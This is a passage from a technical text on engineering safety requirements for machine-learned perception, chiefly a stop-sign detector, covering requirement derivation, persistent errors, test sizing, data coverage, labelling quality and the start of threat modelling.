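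Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that training is at fault. They added training in increasing wind, with 3 million steps at each level, and introduced a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They have not published results for the retrained agent, so it is unknown whether the changes worked.

Splitting the mission into phases also assumes that the drone behaves the same in a separate test as in a complete flight, which is the kind of assumption STPA was meant to avoid. In the test, the drone always starts at the same distance from the tree, but in a real delivery the wind may already have pushed it off course, so it arrives too fast or at an awkward angle. Engineers could check for this by recording the drone's position and speed as it reaches trees during complete flights, and starting the obstacle tests from those values.

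## Turning a hazard into a requirement that a model can be tested against

Hazard analysis produces statements such as "the vehicle enters a junction without stopping". A developer cannot score an object detector against that statement, because the detector outputs a list of bounding boxes and labels. Engineers have to translate the hazard into a limit on the detector's errors, and then into a limit on something they can measure on test images. If they get the translation wrong, the detector can pass every test while the vehicle still runs stop signs.

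Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, describe a procedure for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages run alongside development, and each contributes to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

| Stage | What the engineers do | For the stop-sign detector |
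|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocate safety requirements to the component, whatever technology it uses | Find signs early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measures that suit a model | Set a minimum score on test images |
| 3. Data | State what the data must contain, then collect and check them | Include signs in rain, fog and glare |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons | Weigh missed signs against false ones |
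| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that its developers have not seen | Find how much fog brings the score below the minimum |
| 6. Deployment | Check the model on the real hardware and monitor it in use | Repeat the tests after compressing the weights to fit the vehicle's computer |

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) point out in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS lists what engineers must demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing the requirements. Hawkins himself helped to develop AMLAS.

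### Three requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues start from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of signs along the way gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss in 10,000 miles and the vehicle passed one sign a mile, it could miss 1 sign in 10,000. The camera films each sign many times, so the engineers then work out in how many frames the detector has to find it. They arrive at three requirements:

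- The detector finds any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 percent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They do not show the calculation behind these figures, but at 30 mph the vehicle covers 80 metres in about six seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second films the sign about 180 times in that period, and at 95 percent the detector may miss it in nine of those frames. Nine scattered misses would do no harm, but a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth also reaches 95 percent if the testers pool all the frames. With that detector, a vehicle that passes 20 signs a day would run one of them every day.

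The limit on false signs has the same weakness. One percent of frames at 30 frames a second is 18 false signs a minute, so the vehicle must ignore signs that appear only briefly. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a suitable filter, which treats a false object as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 successive frames, or half a second. If false signs were independent from frame to frame, about 3 in 10¹⁷ such windows would pass the filter. But if the detector mistakes a red advertisement for a sign, it may do so for as long as the advertisement is in view. One percent of an hour is 36 seconds, so the vehicle could stop for six such advertisements an hour, each in view for six seconds, and still meet the requirement.

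A better requirement would limit how long errors last. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with fields for the context, the condition, the measure and its limit, the number of inputs it applies to, and the permitted probability of failure. Filled in with invented figures, it might read: "On city streets in daylight, while a stop sign is within 80 metres on the planned path, the detector shall not miss it in more than 15 consecutive frames, with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 approaches." Testers can count the approaches that break this rule, including any in which the detector never finds the sign.

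### One score for three requirements

At stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software ignores boxes that score below a cut-off chosen by the developers. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, the share of reported boxes that are right. A box counts as right if it overlaps the annotator's box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision is the average of precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of that figure over the types of object.

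This score does not guarantee that a detector meets any of the three requirements. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs, misses the rest at every cut-off and reports no false signs scores 0.90, but the requirement is to find 95 percent. A detector that finds every sign, but with one box in ten false at every cut-off, also scores 0.90. If half the test frames show one sign, this second detector reports false signs in up to 5.6 percent of frames, above the 1 percent allowed.

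A detector can also meet the requirements but fall short on the score. Suppose only 2 frames in 100 contain a sign. A detector that finds 95 percent of them and reports a false sign in just under 1 percent of frames meets both limits, yet about a third of its boxes are false. The score depends on how common signs are in the test set, which the requirements do not specify.

Overlap is a poor substitute for position in metres. With the camera described earlier, a sign 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide. If the software judges distance by the size of the box, a box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall puts the sign almost 5 metres too close, although its overlap with the true box is still 0.88. A sideways error of 1.2 metres, which the requirement allows, moves the box 25 pixels, so it does not overlap the sign at all.

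Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a justification. They propose to use distances calculated on the development images to show that any box counted as an error for poor overlap also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the converse, that any box too far from the true position counts as an error. They also write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and they list precise metrics as an open question. The simplest remedy is to test the three requirements separately and keep the combined score for comparing candidate models.

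Other work confirms that a model can score well on the usual metrics and still be unsafe. In tests reported in *EPSM* (2025), average precision and recall were between 0.82 and 0.90, while a separate safety score for the detections ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. The two kinds of score agreed in most scenes, so ordinary scores are still informative. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also proposes a safety score and checks it against the collision rate in simulated driving, which is a firmer test because a collision is the loss itself. *The missing link* more directly counts only errors that could be hazardous, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres.

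A robustness requirement states that performance must hold while named conditions vary within stated ranges. Paterson and colleagues require the same 0.90 across the six features described earlier, such as rain and fog. They do not specify whether every combination must reach 0.90 or only the average, in which case good results in sunshine could offset bad ones in fog. Shahbeigi and colleagues avoid this by attaching each performance requirement to a named part of the operational design domain. They might start with sunshine, then add rain, and continue until the parts cover every condition that affects the model.

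The ranges need physical units too. In Paterson and colleagues' illustration, the score drops below 0.90 when simulated fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. Engineers can compare that threshold with a domain limit of 200 metres' visibility only if they know what visibility, in metres, 0.5 represents.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of one vehicle following another, in which the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions far more than the detection rate did. Even with a low detection rate, the following vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

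*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives figures for a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector misses the car in 5 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all 14 given frames is about 6 in 10¹⁹. But low sun could cause all 14 misses. *The missing link* notes that whether to assume independence depends on the cause of the errors. Errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, but if a car's shiny surface causes the error, it will recur in every frame.

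An aviation example shows how much this can matter. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, studies a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 frames, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. With independent frames and a miss rate of 0.1 per frame, the chance of seven or more misses is

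Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ for i = 7 to 12, or about 0.00005

This is a quarter of the budget, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per frame. If the detector instead missed one sign in ten for the whole approach and detected all the others in every frame, the miss rate would still be 0.1, but the system would fail in one approach out of ten, which is 500 times the budget.

Pai acknowledges that successive frames are not independent, but argues that the calculation can still be used to set requirements, as long as it isn't used to verify them. That is reasonable only if the limit per taxi operation remains a separate requirement, as it does in Pai's list. Engineers who give the model's developers only the figure of 0.1 would lose the protection that this limit provides.

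### The lane-centring study

Shahbeigi and colleagues translate a numerical requirement on the vehicle into one on the model. Their example is a car that keeps to the centre of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second. A learned component finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
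| Perception | No error above 0.66 metres in the sideways position for more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Tracker | Extrapolate from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Lane detector | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. The figures for the tracker and detector imply 100 frames a second. An error that lasts 143 frames therefore lasts 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

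To get from these limits to the model, the study sets a budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a long run of failures. If each frame fails independently with probability p, then for 94 frames

p⁹⁴ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.798

Over 143 frames, the same calculation allows a failure rate of 0.86 per frame. If failures were independent between frames, a detector that fails in most frames would therefore be acceptable, because an unbroken run of failures would still be very unlikely.

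Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that errors persist, and they make a failure 1.05 times as likely with each successive frame. Multiplying the probabilities for 143 frames reproduces their result:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.027

The study gives no measurement to support the factor of 1.05, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Factor per frame | Highest permitted failure rate in the first frame |
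|---|---|
| 1.00 (independent) | 0.86 |
| 1.02 | 0.21 |
| 1.05 | 0.027 |
| 1.10 | 0.001 |

The formula also produces impossible probabilities of failure. Starting from 0.027, they pass 1 after about 75 frames and reach almost 28 in the last one. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted rate to about 0.24. A sounder model would separate how often a failure starts from how likely it is to continue, and engineers could estimate both from recorded drives. If each failed frame is followed by another with probability 0.90, a run of failures can be allowed to start in about 1 frame in 500, but this falls to about 1 in a million if the probability is 0.95.

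The budget also needs a clearer unit. An hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. If the budget applies to each run, the hourly failure probability could reach 150 times the limit for the whole vehicle. Dividing the budget by 2,500 would correct this and lower the model's permitted rate only from 0.027 to 0.026.

A failure rate of 0.027 implies an accuracy of at least 0.973, but the study sets the requirement at 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. The study balances the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but gives no numbers for either. To justify the lower figure, engineers would have to show that the rest of the system corrects about three errors in four. The one mitigation the study describes in detail, extrapolation by the tracker, stops after 0.94 seconds, so it helps least with the long runs of errors that cause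 the hazard. With the capped formula, 0.889 would be strict enough without any mitigation, but that result would still depend on the unmeasured factor of 1.05.

The other requirements for the model are not entirely consistent either. The study derives recall and precision from the limit of 0.027, not from the looser one that its accuracy figure implies. A recall of 0.910 allows the detector to miss 9 percent of markings. Its errors stay below 2.7 percent of all frames only if fewer than about 29 percent of frames contain a marking, which would be unusual on a motorway. The study also limits the mean squared error in position to "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the limit that the requirement is meant to enforce.

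Shahbeigi and colleagues publish most of the steps, so a reader can find these problems. A requirement of 0.90 stated alone would give a reviewer no reasoning to check. Shahbeigi and colleagues also require engineers to repeat the safety process whenever testers find a reproducible failure, because such a failure invalidates the earlier assumptions.

### How much testing a requirement needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, they can rule out any p that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. The boundary is

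(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the testers can therefore claim a failure probability below about 3/n.

Engineers need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to show that the stop-sign detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000. A hundred vehicles that each pass 20 signs a day would complete that many approaches in 15 days. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 470 million hours. Retraining the model would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that the old results still apply.

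Counting frames instead of hours or approaches does not solve this problem, because the samples have to be independent. Pai calculates that estimating the aircraft detector's error rate closely enough takes at least 26,393 samples. At 12 frames per approach, 2,200 approaches would supply that many frames. But if the detector tends to find or miss a sign throughout an approach, each approach provides closer to one independent sample than 12.

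*The missing link* describes how to divide a target crash rate into parts that engineers can check separately. The parts are the rate at which a dangerous scenario occurs, the chance of a hazardous run of errors within it, and the chance that such a run ends in a crash. Their product is the crash rate. Suppose a cyclist crosses in front of the vehicle at a stop sign once in 1,000 hours, and every missed sign then causes a crash. To stay below 1 crash in 100 million hours, the vehicle must miss the sign in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such encounters. Testing this takes 300,000 staged or simulated encounters, which is far more practical than 300 million hours on the road.

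This approach relies on more assumptions. Somebody has to show that the cyclist appears as rarely as assumed and that the simulation resembles the road. The list of scenarios must also be nearly complete. *The missing link* suggests basing it on a US classification that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But those crashes mostly involve human drivers, and an automated vehicle may crash in ways that people do not.

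### What counts as the specification

These methods set limits on a model's errors, but someone has to define the right answer before anything can count as an error. According to the National Academies, the training examples replace a written specification. Designers then specify how much data the component needs and how the data must vary. They can plot accuracy against the amount of data to estimate how many examples a given accuracy target will take.

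Berry makes a good argument in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that data alone are not enough to determine whether a model is acceptable. Berry imagines using the same stop-sign detector to collect training images, which people then check, and to control a vehicle. Given 1,000 images, 200 of them with stop signs, the detector returns 400, of which 190 are right. Its recall is 95 percent and its precision 47.5 percent. That is useful for collecting images, because people have to check 400 instead of 1,000, but in a vehicle it would cause constant needless stops. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the acceptable use from the unacceptable one.

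Berry concludes that the specification consists of the measures, their acceptable values and the facts about the setting that justify those values. In the earlier notation, the thresholds belong to SPEC, and the claim that the training data represent the world belongs to ASM. Berry suggests human performance as a threshold, and expects that a vehicle that matches people's recall and precision will have no more accidents than they do. This does not follow, because two drivers with the same recall can miss different signs, and one may miss them mainly where cyclists cross. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite Berry's own work to support the point that high recall does not directly translate into safety.

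Berry summarises Kästner's view that choosing training data is requirements engineering, not implementation. On this view, the trained model is a kind of specification that a program has derived from examples. Engineers should therefore ask whether it describes what people want (validation), since there is no separate document for it to match (verification). If a detector misses half-hidden signs because its training examples left them out, the remedy is to change the examples. The drawback is that the model cannot be the standard for its own test, so engineers still need an outside judgement of what it should do.

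The examples may also be labelled inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and repeated their earlier label only 81 percent of the time on average. A written definition would at least expose such inconsistencies. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes building a benchmark for concepts that are hard to specify, such as "pedestrian", and using it to find gaps in a data set. The benchmark might include people on scooters or in wheelchairs. Berry objects that it is unclear how such a list follows from the task, or why it is easier to verify than a requirement to locate pedestrians within half a metre.

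Rahimi's list is still useful, because a tester can check whether the data contain wheelchairs without a full definition of a pedestrian. Shahbeigi and Hawkins likewise favour partial specifications, which state some properties of correct behaviour and leave the rest to the data. For the stop-sign detector, engineers could require that a sign's estimated distance shrink as the vehicle approaches, or that moving the image by one pixel never make a detection disappear. They could test both rules on unlabelled video. A detector could satisfy both and still classify an advertisement as a stop sign, so these rules supplement the limits on errors rather than replace them.

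A partial specification can also support a proof about the whole system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which bound the errors of a learned component without defining what it should recognise. Researchers have used them to verify a lane-keeping system and the automated landing of a drone. If a controller is safe whenever the estimated distance is within 2 metres of the true distance, its designers do not have to define a car in pixels, but they need evidence that the error stays within that bound. For a learned component, that evidence has to come from data.

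## Specifying the data for training and testing

If the evidence for a learned component has to come from data, engineers need requirements for the data as well. In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues ask for four properties:

- Relevance: the data resemble what the component will meet in the system and the place where people will use it.
- Completeness: the data include every condition that the robustness requirement names.
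- Accuracy: errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within stated limits.
- Balance: the data contain enough examples of each class of object.

They write requirements for each property, but a poor data set could meet most of them. The last column below lists suggested stricter versions, with invented figures.

| Property | Published requirement | What would pass | A stricter version |
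|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images are "sufficiently representative" of the vehicle's camera and show only signs found on UK roads | German roads, once the signs unknown in Britain are gone | At least half the images show British roads, and miss rates on the same road differ by less than 1 percentage point between the two cameras |
| Completeness | Images represent each viable combination of the six features | One image of each | At least 59 different signs for each combination |
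| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | A box around the entire image | Each edge of the box is within one pixel of the sign's edge, and at most 1 sign in 100 has no box |
| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Ten of each | At least 10,000 stop signs, and as many red objects that are not stop signs |

Having equal numbers of images in each class has little to do with risk. Paterson and colleagues had too few images of signs warning of particular wild animals, so they merged these signs into one class, and they discarded surplus images of speed limit signs. This doesn't harm a stop-sign detector, but it doesn't help much either, because the object most likely to cause a false stop may be a red advertisement, which is not in the Highway Code.

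### How many combinations to cover

Completeness is the expensive property. The six features, three with four levels and three with three, give the 1,728 combinations mentioned earlier. Suppose the detector must find 95 percent of signs in each. By the zero-failure bound, 59 signs without a miss show this with 95 percent confidence, so the whole test takes

1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images

Each image should show a different sign, or at least a separate approach, so that the samples are independent. Even then the total is optimistic, because a detector that finds 99 percent of signs in every combination has only a 55 percent chance of finding all 59 in any one combination. It would therefore fail the first attempt in about 770 combinations. Testers can allow one miss, but then they need 93 signs for each combination.

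Some combinations are also very rare. If 1 in 100,000 approaches to a sign combines heavy rain, dense fog and a badly damaged sign, 100 vehicles that each pass 20 signs a day would take about eight years to film 59 examples. The word "viable" lets engineers drop combinations that cannot occur, but they should record why. For example, an engineer might wrongly exclude glare in the dark by considering only the sun and forgetting oncoming headlights.

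Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two features, or any three. The detector's six features have 183 pairs of levels, such as heavy rain with a badly damaged sign. Each image covers 15 of these pairs, so about 20 well-chosen combinations of the six features cover them all.

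| What the images cover | Combinations needed | Images, at 59 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of each feature | 4 | 236 |
| Every pair of levels | About 20 | About 1,200 |
| Every triple of levels | 64 | 3,776 |
| Everything | 1,728 | 101,952 |

The saving depends on the assumption that most failures require only a few features to coincide. A test set that covers every pair can still miss failures that require three. Paterson and colleagues give fog, a partly hidden sign and low light as an example of a combination that is hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems. Twenty combinations can include at most 400 of the 847 triples of levels.

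*M³-Test* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on how engineers divide up the features. If they merge rain and fog into one "weather" feature with 16 levels, covering every pair will include rain, fog and darkness together, but this takes at least 64 combinations. *M³-Test* judges a reduced set of tests by comparing the failures it exposes with those the complete set exposes. Engineers could do this for the detector by running all 1,728 combinations once on synthetic images and checking which failures the 20 would have missed.

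Developers can apply the same counting to data they already have, as *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* proposes. If a collection contains 150 of the 183 pairs, they can film the other 33 next.

### Situation coverage

An image of a sign in fog does not show what else is happening on the road. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed measuring the range of situations in which testers have tried a robot, and acknowledged that it is difficult to justify confidence on that basis. In an early trial, reported in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted faults in a simple driving program and found that situation coverage was only very slightly better than random tests at finding these faults. They expected it to help more with complex, mature software.

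Researchers at York published three further applications in 2025. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a simulated drone in a mine. Five features with two values each, such as normal light or total darkness, make 32 situations. A program picks situations at random, flies the drone through them, and reports the share it has tried. The drone hit a bar in the dark, and the tests exposed three planted faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people. The researchers did not compare the method with another, so the doubt raised by the 2019 trial remains. Complete coverage is also weak evidence of safety, because a single flight without a collision only rules out a failure rate above 95 percent in that situation.

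*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities to a grid of 16 situations for a warehouse vehicle. In its example, the chance of failure at each step is 1 percent when nothing is nearby and 7 percent when a person is present, which shows engineers where more data would be most useful. However, the method removes any situation that does not occur during testing, so it could drop a rare, dangerous one. It would be better to keep these situations in the grid as a list of data still to collect.

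The third application concerns the camera itself. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 things that can degrade a car's images, such as a scratched lens, and sorts them into five groups. It combines them only within each group, which gives 252 situations. Combining them across groups as well would give about 81 million. As a result, no situation includes both a scratched lens and low light, because the two belong to different groups. A vibrating mount and a misplaced camera are also never combined, although the researchers note that they go together. The researchers have not yet tested a detector with this proposed approach.

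### Accuracy targets and learning curves

Covering all operating conditions equally in the data does not account for some errors being more harmful than others. The National Academies describe a scenario-based approach that does. Engineers divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each component in each scenario. The target is stricter where an error could do more harm. Developers can work towards a strict target by collecting more examples of that scenario or by weighting errors in it more heavily during training.

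To estimate how many examples they need, developers train on increasing amounts of data and plot a learning curve. A common form is

e(n) = c + a × n⁻ᵇ

Here e is the error rate after training on n images, a and b describe how fast it falls, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the detector misses 8 percent of signs on wet nights after training on 1,000 wet-night images, 4 percent after 4,000 and 2 percent after 16,000. The error halves whenever the data quadruple, so b is ½. If c is zero, the detector will reach 1 percent with 64,000 images.

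But a curve with c at 1 percent fits almost as well. It gives 8, 3.8 and 2.1 percent at the same three points, and never reaches 1 percent. Developers who trust the first curve could pay for 48,000 more images and still miss the target. They should look at the remaining errors before they buy data. More images will help if the detector misses kinds of sign that are rare in the training data, but not if a hedge hides the sign or the labels are wrong. Developers can also leave the target at 2 percent and add a map of signs, if that costs less and the map's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

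According to Paterson and colleagues, when a separate team specifies data for verification, the data must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete. They should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, including the extremes of each range. Such a set exposes failures well, but a model's overall score on it predicts performance on the road only after the team has reweighted the errors by condition.

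### Labels need requirements too

For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in automotive perception and identified 18 types of labelling problem. Many begin before annotation starts. One project used a US class list that omitted trams. Some guidelines ran to 140 pages, and annotators often did not know what the data were for. One interviewee mentioned clients who ask for "pixel-perfect accuracy like a 10-pixel margin". That margin may be reasonable for a nearby lorry but not for a stop sign 80 metres away, which is only 16 pixels wide.

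Clear labelling rules cost money, but so does working without them. In *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), one interviewee estimates that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for a single labelling rule. Each rule states when it applies, what the annotator does, why, and how somebody will check the label. For the stop sign, a rule might read, "When something hides part of a stop sign, on any road in the domain, the annotator shall draw the box around the whole sign, with each edge within one pixel of its estimated position." The reason would be that the software estimates distance from the size of the box. An annotator who knows this can make a sensible choice in cases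 the rule does not cover.

A companion document records what the client and the annotation company have agreed, including who may change the labelling rules. In the worked example, the leader of the data team owns the rules, and a major revision requires retraining every annotator. The example also counts anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, which would have settled how to label the woman in the Tempe crash.

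The same example requires annotators to find more than 99 percent of road users and includes a weekly audit of 10 percent of the work. For a batch of 1,000 frames, the auditors check 100. If those frames show 100 road users and all of them have boxes, the auditors can be 95 percent confident only that the annotators find more than 97 percent. To show 99 percent with the same confidence, they would need to check 299 road users and find none missed. Peng and colleagues match their documents to at least one cause of each of the 18 problems, but they have not yet measured whether labels improve in practice.

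Agreement between annotators is a common measure of label quality, but it can be high even when the labels are poor. Annotators of *BMD-45* (2026), a collection of traffic-camera images, agreed on vehicle types with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yet their combined labels missed about one in six of the objects that experts had labelled. Kappa measured whether annotators assigned the same vehicle type to a box, so it did not account for vehicles that had no box.

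Whether two annotators agree on an object's position depends on how much their boxes must overlap. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) warns that a fixed overlap threshold hides how serious a disagreement is. For example, two boxes with the same centre have an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.5 if one is 1.41 times as wide and as tall as the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the annotators count as agreeing, even if the sign's distance estimated from the size of one box is 80 metres and from the other 57.

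Annotators can also all be wrong in the same direction. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found position errors that grew with an object's speed, because the labelling process did not account for its movement. Nearby objects were as badly affected as distant ones. Such an error would affect labels for the moving cyclist on the crossing road but not for a stationary stop sign, and adding annotators who follow the same process would not correct it.

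Missing boxes are the most common error. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of missing boxes equalled 57 percent of the number of original labels. Many were in areas that the original annotators had deliberately left out. The figure fell to 2.4 percent when only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and on which the new annotators largely agreed were counted.

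The count that matters depends on the requirement. With the camera described earlier, a stop sign is at least 40 pixels tall only within about 31 metres, roughly the distance a vehicle needs to stop gently from 30 mph. A detector that has to find signs at 80 metres needs good labels for much smaller objects.

Suppose a test set shows 1,000 signs and the annotators overlooked 100 small ones. A detector finds 882 of the 900 labelled signs, so its recall appears to be 98 percent. If it finds only 30 of the other 100, its true recall is 91 percent, and those 30 correct detections count as false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but not for showing that one meets a fixed limit.

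### Requirements from data sheets and model cards

Developers often build on data and models made by others. A data sheet describes how a data set was made and what it contains, and a model card describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff examined ten of each in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). On average, 83 percent of the sentences in the model cards and 88 percent in the data sheets contained information relevant to requirements. They looked for good examples, so typical documents may contain less.

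Turning the statements in a data sheet into requirements takes judgement. If the data sheet states that all the images come from Germany, engineers can record the environment assumption that German images can stand in for British ones, or write a requirement to add British images. Common templates built around the word "shall" handle such limitations badly, since nobody wants to require that the images be German. Volere, a template with separate fields for assumptions, risks and open issues, had room for all the relevant information.

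Describing the same data more than once can also obscure a limitation if one description omits a detail. The data sheet for CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray collection, describes its radiologists' labels several times. In one place it specifies that radiologists labelled the validation and test sets, but in another it mentions only "strong radiologist-annotated ground truth". An engineer who copied the second description might assume that radiologists had also labelled the training images, when software had labelled them.

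These documents also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, who said that sensors, models and regional rules changed faster than the written requirements. After a change of camera, for example, a data sheet may no longer support the claim that the data are relevant.

### Conditions that nobody listed

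All these methods need a list of conditions, and the list may omit one that matters. Developers could fill all 1,728 combinations with German images in which every sign stands on the right, and coverage would be complete because the side of the road is not one of the six features. Adding it would double the number of combinations, but developers would first have to recognise that it was missing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation and calls for tests to cover the essential ones, but engineers must still decide which those are.

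Software that flags unfamiliar inputs offers only partial protection. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task requires. If every sign in the training images stood upright, the network may not represent tilt, and the software may not flag a sign hanging from one bolt.

It helps to have several teams write their lists separately, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many conditions are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 conditions and another lists 30, with 24 in common. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they listed 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The true number of conditions is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same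 things. An outside list, such as the 900 entries that vision experts compiled with guide words, can supply some of the missing conditions.

Engineers can also look for failures caused by conditions that aren't on the list. The National Academies suggest altering the background of test images, which could reveal that a detector relies on something irrelevant. Part of the budget can also go to approaches chosen at random from the vehicle's routes. A sample of 3,000 approaches has a 95 percent chance of including any given condition that affects 1 approach in 1,000. For a condition that affects 1 in 100,000, the same chance takes about 300,000 approaches. Somebody then has to look through the detector's misses for a common cause and add it to the list.

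## Threat modelling for a learned component

Somebody who wants a detector to fail will look for the conditions that its developers forgot to list. Threat modelling is a way to find those conditions first, along with the other ways into the system. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

- What are we working on?
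- What can go wrong?
- What will we do about each problem?
- Did we do a good job?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?" Shostack advises against this because a team may then think it has to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. In answering the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* requires only a "good enough" job, which Shostack considers a useful standard for beginners but a distraction from improving over time.

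### Drawing the system

Engineers usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the version Microsoft used, which shows processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), interactors (people and systems outside the design), and the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. An attacker on the less trusted side doesn't have to use the maker's software or follow its rules.

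Hernan and colleagues also suggest checking that no data appear from nowhere. A first diagram of the stop-sign vehicle would probably fail this check, because it would start at the camera and show a detector whose weights have no source. Tracing the weights back brings in the suppliers. In the text version below, ‖ marks a trust boundary:

- Image supplier ‖→ image store → training program
- Image store ‖→ annotation company ‖→ label store → training program
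- Maker of the truck model ‖→ starting weights → training program
- Training program → finished weights ‖→ detector
- Road ‖→ camera software → detector → object database → decision component → brakes
- Detector → dashboard ‖→ anyone in the car
- Camera software ‖→ image store, for retraining

The first three lines and the last exist only because the detector is learned. The dashboard shows which signs the car has recognised, so it is a query interface, a way to give the model an input and see its answer.

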